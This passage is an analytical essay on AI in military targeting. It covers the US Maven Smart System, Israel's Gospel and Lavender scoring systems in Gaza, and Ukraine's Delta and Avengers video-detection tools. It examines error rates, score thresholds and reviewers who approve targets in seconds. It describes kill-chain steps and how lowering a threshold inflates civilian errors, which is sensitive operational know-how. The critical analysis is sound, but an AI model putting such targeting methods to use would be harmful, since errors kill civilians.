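A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces could strike there only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

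The increase had begun earlier. A January 2018 report, preserved on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* page, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number of the year before. Maven was in use for only the last few weeks of that year. The study largely compares two sets of rules, because its "before" period combines a long stretch under strict rules with a shorter one under loose rules, while its "after" period came once the rules had been loosened.

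Holding the number of strikes constant would not isolate Maven's effect either. Maven was meant to find more targets and shorten the time needed to strike them, so it may have led to some of the additional strikes. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records for that. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

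The study's more modest conclusion holds up. There is no public evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians or made strikes more accurate. This weakens claims that it did, but it doesn't show that Maven made things worse, although the headline could easily give that impression. Asked about the findings, Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published part of its reply has no figures.

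### From yellow boxes to strike orders

By the time of the Barisha raid, Palantir had replaced Google and the programme was moving beyond detection. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation designed for rapid deployment, received a directive to become the Army's "first AI-enabled corps". A series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon followed. At first, according to John Cogbill, one of the corps' generals, soldiers ran AI over wide-area surveillance to identify potential targets, then passed those targets digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024).

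The Maven Smart System is the platform in which these steps came together. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS. They can include drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and documents. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show roughly what a user would do about the lorry with the rocket launcher:

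1. A computer-vision model finds the lorry in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box round it.
2. The user selects the box and sees which aircraft or batteries are near enough to strike.
3. The system ranks these options and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. The user watches the result through the same feeds.

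The software filters in the first step and makes recommendations in the third. The system now covers the whole kill chain, from finding a target to assessing the strike. Palantir has since added language models to it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and that "humans were literally moving detections left and right" between them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number as "six, eight, ten". Staff sometimes had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a 2024 assessment that described the manual process as "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors".

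Each transfer did, however, put the detection in front of another person, who might have noticed that the launcher looked like a timber lorry. How often that happened is unknown, and a bored clerk retyping coordinates is a weak safeguard. But when the Pentagon eliminated the copying errors, it also removed these people from the process. Everything on the officer's screen, from the map to the ranked list of weapons, now comes from one platform, so a mistake in how it combined the feeds could affect all of it.

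The ranking can also influence the decision, because an officer in a hurry will tend to begin at the top of the list. Time to strike, distance and fuel measure how quickly and easily a unit can attack. CSIS writes that the system also shows where civilians are, but the fastest and nearest option isn't necessarily the one with the smallest blast.

Maven's place in the bureaucracy changed along with its function. It started in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and in 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the chief digital and AI office. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered all oversight of the Maven Smart System moved to the digital office and asked officials to consider a permanent home in a future office for joint command and control. He also made it a programme of record,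 which gives it a lasting line in the budget. Joe O'Callaghan, one of the system's architects, told the Army War College's podcast War Room (2026) that commands have since applied it to logistics and disaster relief. Maven grew from an image-analysis tool into one for running operations without anyone having to decide in a single step to hand over targeting.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

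The most quoted evidence for Maven is a comparison of about 20 soldiers using the system with the more than 2,000 people who staffed the US military's cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

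The comparison is between an exercise and a war. It also concerns efficiency, and a cell can efficiently process targets that turn out to be wrong. The bomber sent after Saddam Hussein in 2003 needed only minutes, but Saddam was still alive afterwards. A fairer test of judgement would give both cells the same targets, including some that are really schools or decoys, and count how many of those each rejected.

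The corps has since set a higher goal, which Army Times quotes as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are minor, and the figure was an aspiration. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which was not enough time to find out what it needed to know.

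Maven's users now far outnumber the small group that developed it. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran increased demand. Mazol did not say how many of them work on targets, and many may be planning supplies. The 18th Airborne Corps learned how the software behaves through years of exercises, which someone who received an account this summer has not had. Patriot's history suggests that armies tend to cut training when they automate.

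Supporters argue that the system removes drudgery and leaves judgement intact. CSIS argues that it can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Stanley promotes AI as a way to make better decisions faster. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The best support comes from Cukor, who said in March 2026 that, before such technology, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a ten-hour shift includes 18 minutes of analysis, and software that halved the time spent gathering data would free almost five hours.

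That argument works if the staff isn't cut. If Cukor's rough figure held for the 2,000 people of 2003, together they did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time. A cell of 20 can do at most 20 people's worth, even if software does all the gathering. The saved hours can go into more thought per target or into a smaller staff, and the 18th Airborne comparison is famous because the staff was smaller. Software now does some of the analysis too, so the work may be no worse, but then part of the judgement has moved to the machine, which contradicts the official account.

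CSIS bases its claim about judgement on people reviewing and validating the labels the software produces. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, this review can catch the 45 lorries wrongly marked as launchers, but not the 40 launchers the software missed. The claim also assumes that people check the labels properly. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, holds that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations "without corroborating that evidence", though this is a general claim and not a measurement of Maven's users. Two figures would largely settle how well the review works: how often users reject what the system marks, and how much they find when they search what it left unmarked. The Pentagon may well have both, but neither appears to be public.

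### People in two steps out of six

In the summer of 2026, a claim spread that people remain in only two of the six stages of an attack. It traces back to *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report by the AI Now Institute and Airwars. According to Antipov (2026), in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop, only on paper"), an article on a Russian security-news site, the report took it from a recent book on American military AI. Antipov does not name the book, which is probably Manson's. In some operations, Antipov writes, people took a direct part in two stages and partly supervised a third, while the other three ran automatically. Antipov's headline has AI already running four of the six stages, which omits the limit to some operations and counts the partly supervised stage as automatic.

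So the number rests on one book's account of certain unidentified operations. It also depends on how an attack is divided into steps. The AI Now and Airwars report uses its own six stages, from sensor data to assessment after the strike, rather than any state's official kill chain. A blogger writing as chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, also gives AI four of six steps, but they are different steps: identify, locate, filter for lawful targets, prioritise, assign to a unit and fire. People still do the legal filtering and the firing. Dividing the same operation into the Navy's list of 28 functions would produce another fraction.

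Counting steps is a poor way to measure control, because a person can be present at a step and unable to check anything. The report's fictional example shows this. Software intercepts a text message from a man called Christo and translates it as "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A scoring system rates Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, just enough to classify him as a member. The rules require the analyst to review the evidence before confirming the score, and allow three minutes to do so. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the score.

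## Israel in Gaza: software that nominates targets

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have said that the military used software in Gaza to score almost every resident and nominate targets, and that each target was reviewed for about 20 seconds. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Israeli military denies most of what they said.

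In Gaza, software proposed the targets, whereas in Maven's demonstrations it ranked weapons for a target that a user had picked. These nominations are harder to check than labels on an image, because no picture shows whether a man in ordinary clothes belongs to the military wing of Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza. Someone has to infer it from his calls, his movements and informants' reports.

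Nomination also means that an officer starts with a name and needs a reason to take it off the list, whereas an officer working by hand gathers evidence about a suspect until it justifies an attack.

### Why the army ran short of targets

In earlier wars, the Israeli army called senior commanders "human targets" and was prepared to bomb them at home with civilians nearby. To add a commander to the target list, an officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's role, find his address and learn when he was there. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* adds that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it. Staff could complete these steps for a few dozen commanders.

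The air force kept running out of targets. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of fighting in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-based system produced 100 a day in 2021. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

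On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. According to the six officers, the army then made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion some 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war.

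The slow approval of targets had limited the bombing, even if nobody intended it as a safeguard. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That is plausible for strikes on junior militants, because the army had not routinely tracked them and did not know who they were. It is less convincing for the first five days, when the army bombed 2,687 targets, 1,329 of which it classed as "power targets". These include high-rises and public buildings, which an army can find without using AI to score their residents.

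### The Gospel: proposing buildings

The Israeli military acknowledges using the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. In November 2023 it said the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official said the resulting strikes did minimal damage to non-combatants. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military also claimed the Gospel reduced civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets.

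Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an algorithm that processes surveillance data and lists structures to attack, including tunnels, high-rises and the family homes of suspected militants. Little else is public about how it works. A photograph may help an analyst confirm a rocket launch site, but the case for attacking a family home depends on who lives there, so wrongly identifying a resident as a militant makes the home a mistaken target.

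A person looked at each target, but a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the reviewer "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who worked in the army's targets division, which has hundreds of staff, said they followed a checklist and felt judged by the number of targets produced.

### Lavender: scoring people

Lavender, as the officers and outside researchers describe it, turned surveillance of a population into a list of names:

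1. The army collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, mention phone locations, payments, video, drone data and family relations.
2. Developers gave the software data on known militants, and it searched for the characteristics they shared.
3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
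4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it became a possible target.
5. An officer reviewed the name. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, then alerted staff when the person entered the family home.

The second step probably used positive-unlabelled learning. To train an ordinary classifier, developers might supply 1,000 pictures of rocket launchers and 1,000 of timber lorries. Here they had some confirmed launchers and a huge number of unsorted vehicles. The software can rank the unsorted vehicles by how closely they resemble the launchers, but without confirmed lorries, someone has to check a sample by hand to measure how often it is wrong.

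Sariel's book lists characteristics that could raise a person's score in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Nobody outside the military knows which characteristics Lavender used or how much each counted. If it used changes of phone or address, the war could have raised civilians' scores, since bombing and evacuation orders forced people to move, and families lost phones or passed them on.

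The examples of "known militants" were also doubtful. A source who worked with the data scientists told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on rescue workers' phone habits will tend to flag other people with similar habits as militants.

### Twenty seconds each

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's nominations by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants without examining the underlying intelligence. They only had to check that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. B., a senior officer, spent about 20 seconds on each person and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

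Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, which B. described as its peak. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in three working days. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be wrongly marked. This review would remove any women among them, but it could not detect a man marked by mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

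The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not how many were killed. No public count shows how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and the officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, roughly when others say the army began adopting the lists automatically. Another said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza.

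The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the sample was 300 people, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000 errors, allowing for chance alone. The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas" but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. A checker who accepted any affiliation with Hamas could have counted a policeman as correctly identified.

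The number of nominations is another reason to doubt the 90% accuracy figure. If 90% of the 37,000 people nominated were militants, Lavender had found 33,300, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, so the numbers need not match. But it would be remarkable for a system to find nearly every militant with so few mistakes. It seems more likely that the longest list used a broad definition of a militant or had an error rate above 10%.

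### Lowering the threshold

Officers could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. The highest scorers most resemble known militants, so each step down the scale adds people who resemble them less, and a larger share of those will be civilians. Invented figures show the effect:

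| | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly marked | 500 | 3,500 |
| Share wrongly marked | 5% | 17.5% |
| Review at 20 seconds each | 56 hours | 111 hours |

The list doubles and the number of errors rises sevenfold, but the work looks the same to the officer reviewing it. Each case still takes 20 seconds, and the person listed is still nearly always a man. Someone would have to check a new sample to discover that the error rate had risen. The officers describe only one such check, before the army began adopting the lists automatically.

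The army could also lengthen the list by broadening its definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that when it did, the machine brought up civil defence staff and police officers who posed little danger to soldiers.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. has a fair point about grief and anger, and human analysts make mistakes too. Comparing their error rate with Lavender's on the same people would test B.'s view. An error could get a whole household killed, because the army was choosing whom to bomb at home and reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. That risk existed even though Lavender's reported accuracy was good by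 ordinary standards, since 3,700 wrong names would be fewer than two in every thousand residents.

### The military's reply

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the military's statement. It makes these points:

- The military does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.
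- Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.
- Information systems are only tools for analysts. Directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.
- Members of an organised armed group, and people taking a direct part in hostilities, are lawful targets. Israel's policy on this did not change during the war.
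- Procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The military does not strike when the expected harm is excessive, and commanders judge this on what they know beforehand.
- The military chooses weapons with the surroundings and nearby civilians in mind. Unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces, its aircraft release them with high precision, and most of the munitions it used were guided.
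- Hamas places fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and uses civilians as human shields. The military directs strikes only at military targets, and investigates exceptional incidents.
- It "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Israel's denial that the software makes predictions is the hardest to accept. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. A score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction, even if the army stores it in a database. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also compared the software to a glorified Excel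 sheet, but a spreadsheet can hold such scores too.

The claim about independent checks is harder to judge. The lecturer also said that people "of flesh and blood" take the decisions. A directive may require a check that busy officers skip, but the six officers said the army had removed the requirement itself for junior militants. The length of the list does not prove them right, because the army may have had enough staff to check it. At an hour per person, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have examined 37,000 people in 37 days, and the targets division had hundreds of staff.

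A few internal records would largely settle the dispute:

- the written order on how officers should treat Lavender's nominations, and any later changes to it;
- logs showing which intelligence a reviewer opened for each target and for how long;
- the share of nominations that reviewers rejected;
- the dates and sizes of changes to the threshold;
- the results of the original sample, and of any later ones.

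An outside investigator could check 400 randomly chosen struck targets to see how often the analyst had consulted anything besides the score. If analysts had done so in nearly every case, the officers' account would be wrong, or true only of a short period. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the military's systems, though it judges that the evidence suggests the military put speed ahead of accuracy.

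### What has come out since

More witnesses and legal arguments have since become public, but those logs have not. In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026) published *‘NAZA’* to introduce their documentary of the same name, which is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to the film's website (NAZA Documentary, 2026), 24 Israeli intelligence officers describe how the army approved civilian deaths before each strike. This number of witnesses makes the 2024 account harder to dismiss as the complaints of a few people, but Abraham reported both the account and the film, and some of the witnesses may be the same. The interviews the Guardian published in 2024 are not separate confirmation either, because they contain many of the same quotations.

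Later papers can make the evidence look broader than it is. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems used for state control, lists a 10% error margin among the features of Lavender's use, but this figure appears to repeat the 2024 estimate. The paper also argues that letting operators defer to the system limits their opportunities to contest its results, which is a reasonable reading of the officers' testimony.

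In a June 2026 paper, Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Human Rights Watch had earlier given one reason for this view. Those laws presume that a person is a civilian, whereas a score threshold leads its users to presume that everyone above it is a target. The objection is strong if the score was enough to approve a strike. If analysts built an independent case each time, the score was only a lead, and the lawfulness of a strike would depend more on that case and on the expected civilian harm.

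Ben Daniel makes a different legal argument, that examining attacks one at a time reveals little about the total harm when an army produces thousands of targets. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 the month before. Neither figure separates out deaths from strikes that began with a software nomination.

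### What the reviewer could know

By the officers' account, the reviewer had almost no independent information. B. was presumably listening to a phone that the system had linked to the target. If the militant had given that phone to his brother, B. would still have heard a man's voice and approved the strike. Reading the raw intelligence would have helped, but much of it was probably the data that had produced the score. An informant's report, a captured document or an analyst who knew the family could have provided an independent check.

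People did catch an error made by an Israeli translation system. Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that, according to an Associated Press investigation, the system had confused an Arabic word for a payment with one for a payload, and people went on a target list as a result. Someone who knows Arabic can spot that mistake by reading the original message, but there is no equivalent text to check a score of 83 against.

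The army created the time pressure itself. A Patriot crew had a minute to respond to what looked like an incoming missile, but a junior militant asleep at home would usually still be alive and traceable the following week. In one case, the officers said, staff learned at 8 p.m. that a target was at home, and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Nobody checked again during those seven hours, although there was enough time to do so. The target had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

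The officers could stop a strike by rejecting a name or declining to pass on a house. They had considerable authority, but the examples they gave were of adding targets. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. Intentions are unusually clear here, because several officers described pressure to produce more targets and none described a reward for finding a mistake.

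Other checks had also weakened. According to +972 Magazine, software estimated how many civilians were in a house by reducing its number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten counted as five, even if other displaced families had moved in. The army dropped its usual assessment of who had died in strikes on junior militants. Staff often did not know whether they had killed the intended target, so they could not use the strikes to check whether one name in ten was still wrong.

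## Ukraine: AI that reads battlefield video

Ukraine's armed forces first used AI to analyze video and audio. Software identifies Russian equipment in drone video, transcribes and searches intercepted conversations, and plots the results on a map that soldiers share. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a 2024 CSIS paper by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, found that AI in the war was largely experimental and "overwhelmingly geared toward supportive functions". Drones that steer themselves to a target have spread since then, but the video software dates from the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022.

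It mostly looks for tanks, guns and lorries, which a person can often recognise in the picture.

### From a drone's camera to a fire order

Delta is the shared map and the software around it. Volunteers began building it in 2016, without AI. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and its developers started adding AI for video and text the following year. Vezha is the part of Delta that streams drone video, and Avengers is the computer-vision software that marks equipment in it. Bondar's later study, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and The Insider's *General AI* describe most of the chain. For a Russian lorry with a rocket launcher, parked beside a wood, it would run roughly like this:

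1. A reconnaissance drone films the lorry, and Vezha streams the video to operators elsewhere.
2. Software ranks the incoming streams. Those showing combat or moving equipment go to the top, and those over empty fields go to the bottom.
3. Avengers marks the lorry as a launcher.
4. Operators, several of whom can watch the same stream, decide what the object is and log it with a screenshot.
5. The entry appears on Delta's map, which almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet.
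6. A module called Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, and a commander orders a drone crew or an artillery battery to attack.
7. Soldiers record any hit in Delta.

At the time of Bondar's second study, people still did most of the classifying and logging in the fourth step. The software probably had the most influence in the second step, where it affected which streams people watched. Ranking streams by activity makes sense when there are too few operators, but they may then miss a gun that has sat motionless under a net for two days.

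Vezha's team also analysed recordings afterwards. Because the software takes a lot of computing power, the team saved it for the hardest footage, filmed from high up or at low resolution, while people watched the clear video from low-flying drones. This was efficient, but it meant the software was used on the footage where people were least able to check its results, since an operator who sees only a grey smudge has little basis for rejecting the label "howitzer".

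Much of artillery's gain in speed came from software without AI. Another volunteer group built one such program, Kropyva, in 2014. A soldier enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program calculates the aim and sends both to the nearest available battery. According to Bondar's first study, 90 to 95% of Ukrainian artillery units use Kropyva, and it cuts the time between order and strike by up to a factor of ten.

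### Intercepts, chats and engine noise

Griselda, a Ukrainian company's system for searching text and speech, does work that once required many human listeners. It transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out names, places and equipment, and links them to earlier mentions. It does the same with the group chats where Ukrainian soldiers report sightings, some of which receive thousands of messages a day. For example, a message about a launcher behind a grain store becomes a marker on Delta's map, and a nearby drone operator can fly over to look.

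The founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, told CSIS that this reduces the need for human labour by an estimated 99%. The study's summary repeats the figure as a general finding about sound and text analysis, without attributing it to Teplukhin, who sells the system. If the estimate is right, one person now does the work of 100. That person could listen again to perhaps one conversation in 100, so a misheard village name would normally go unnoticed until somebody flew there.

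Zvook, a network of microphones, listens for drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar to detect well. Its detections usually reach Delta within 12 seconds, and its false-alarm rate is 1.6%. CSIS doesn't report how often it misses drones, which may matter more than false alarms. Ukraine keeps many radars switched off because Russia can locate and attack them when they transmit, and turns them on mainly after an acoustic alert. If the microphones miss a drone, the radar that might have detected it may stay off. When a new type of drone appears, developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the software. Civilians provide a separate check by reporting what they see in the sky through ePPO, a phone app with about 200,000 active users.

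### The published figures

Most of the numbers about Ukraine's battlefield AI come from the ministry that runs it:

| Figure | Who gives it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of enemy equipment identified | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | False alarms, and results for camouflaged targets |
| Over 100,000 video streams analysed a month | Same ministry | How long the streams are, and how many a person also watches |
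| Up to 90% of analysts' time saved | Same ministry, for detection in images and video only | The typical saving |
| 15 to 20 minutes or more to arrange artillery fire manually, in the past | Same ministry | The time it takes now |
| 99% less labour on intercepts | Griselda's founder | How he estimated it, and how many errors the transcripts contain |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* gives the 70% as a share of the equipment shown in Vezha's video, not of all Russian equipment at the front. Calculating that share requires knowing how much equipment the video shows. If the ministry relied on its analysts' labels, a tank that neither the analysts nor the software noticed would not count as a miss. The true share could therefore be lower than 70%, particularly for well-hidden equipment. In *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, which announced that Vezha had joined Delta, the ministry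 said it was still improving detection of forces that were camouflaged or in dense woods.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had already given the same 70% figure in 2025, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. It may have reused the old number, or the software may have improved while Russian crews got better at hiding, in which case a steady 70% would be an achievement.

False alarms could easily outnumber real finds, because most drone video shows fields and trees. West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, from late 2024, cites a ministry count of 12,000 pieces of equipment spotted each week, or about 52,000 a month. That rate would total 624,000 a year, so the count almost certainly includes many vehicles more than once. With 100,000 streams a month, one false alarm per stream would produce almost twice as many false alarms as reported finds. This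 comparison is loose because the volume of video has grown since 2024.

The ministry probably knows Avengers' false-alarm rate. According to CSIS, the Avengers team measures false alarms on a set of test images that its models have not been trained on. For a given Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone netting. The ministry has a fair reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy could learn from them which disguises work. In 2024, it declined to tell reporters anything about Avengers.

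### Why video came first

Ukraine was short of soldiers and had more drone video than they could watch. The Japan Times (2024) reports that OCHI, a nonprofit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of it since 2022. One analyst watching ten hours a day would need almost 550 years to watch it all. If AI watches the footage of empty fields, soldiers can do other work. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI-driven army*, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, calls AI "our asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage".

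Maven's founders faced a similar backlog, but they had to pay people far from the fighting to label images. In Ukraine, much of the labelling is a by-product of the war. When an operator logs a tank with a screenshot, the screenshot becomes a labelled image. Soldiers entered more than 200,000 hits in June 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026) ("More than 6,600 drone hits are added to DELTA every day"). A dedicated team also annotates new video, and by 2025 it was processing thousands of clips a day. The ministry lets Ukrainian companies train their own models on the resulting five million labelled frames, most of them from Delta.

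Soldiers at the front label only what they have found, so a gun that nobody noticed is missing from the data. Software trained on these records will therefore tend to be good at finding the kinds of things people already find. Adding images of camouflaged equipment, as the Avengers team does in its tests, partly corrects this.

Such training can also go out of date quickly. In early 2022, Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian highways, and the volunteers who became the Avengers team trained their first models on video from roadside cameras. When Russia withdrew from the north, the columns disappeared and the models became mostly useless. The team had to start collecting and labelling drone footage, in which vehicles appear from above and at many different sizes.

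Law had little influence on which tasks were handed to AI first. As of 2024, Ukraine's digital ministry did not plan to propose any regulation of AI in defence. The defence ministry does attach ethical requirements to grants from Brave1, its programme for defence start-ups. But Bondar's account suggests that developers started with tasks where the software worked and soldiers were asking for help. In her second study, she says full autonomy was absent mainly because the technology was not yet good enough.

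### What soldiers nearby can check

A mistake by Avengers is easier to find than a mistake by Lavender, because soldiers near the object can look at it again, whereas the army in Gaza often never learned whom it had killed. If a vehicle marked as a launcher might be a timber lorry, the battery can ask for a drone to fly lower. Firing at the wrong object also wastes the unit's ammunition and may give away its position. If Avengers fails to mark a launcher, soldiers can discover the mistake when the launcher opens fire.

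So the first condition of control, information that does not come from the system, is often met near the front, but this depends on how the target is checked a second time. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns as decoys. The summary of Bondar's second study describes AI as countering decoys, but the study later lists them among the things that confuse both software and people. Another drone with the same kind of camera may just film the same inflatable tank from another side. A thermal camera is a better check because it can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently.

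Delta can make one sighting look like two. If an operator uses Vezha to log a launcher, and Griselda creates a second marker from a soldier's group chat message about the same launcher, an officer who sees both markers might take them for independent reports. It isn't publicly known whether Delta has a safeguard against this.

Checks on targets are weakest far from the front. The Insider reports that Ukraine uses Palantir's software to analyse and plan strikes deep inside Russia, against targets as far as 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front line. Ukrainian patrols cannot inspect these targets, so planners depend much more on satellite images and databases.

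Time is scarcer than information. The ministry calls the delay of manually arranged fire "effectively unacceptable" and treats the time from detection to engagement as the primary measure of effectiveness, so units have a reason to use the minutes they save to fire sooner. That is sensible against a launcher that will drive off after one salvo. But a gun dug into a wood will probably still be there in half an hour, so units can take a second look with little risk of losing the target.

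People are well placed to stop an attack until the order to fire, because a detection does not launch a weapon. It is harder to judge whether there are enough analysts to check the detections. In 2025, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* reported half the volume of video that the ministry reports now, but it counted only video from fixed-wing drones. If the volume doubled and analysts needed 90% less time per stream, their total work would still have fallen by 80%, leaving plenty of time for checking. If the usual saving were 50%, the extra video would have used up all the time saved.

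### The AI centre and the step to recommendations

In March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened Defence AI Centre A1 with support from the British government. The ministry's *Artificial intelligence in warfare* lists the centre's battlefield priorities first: systems that analyse combat data, predict what Russian forces will do and model possible responses, along with autonomous drones and ground robots. It then lists procurement, auditing and recruitment, followed by weapons design. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, Tsvok calls the automation of military paperwork a "bureaucracy killer".

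By September, several combat units were testing the centre's SPECTR platform, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. SPECTR looks for patterns in battlefield data, recommends plans to commanders and does routine headquarters work. Tsvok said in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that the eventual aim is a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from a frontline unit to strategic command.

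This would move Ukraine's software from filtering to recommending, and the checks that work for video would not work for its recommendations. A drone can check whether a launcher is there, but not whether Russia will attack a certain village on Thursday. If the commander sends reinforcements and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the attack. Commanders have always had to act on forecasts like this, but they can ask a staff officer for reasons. Tsvok accepts that AI systems must also be able to explain their outputs if soldiers are to trust them.

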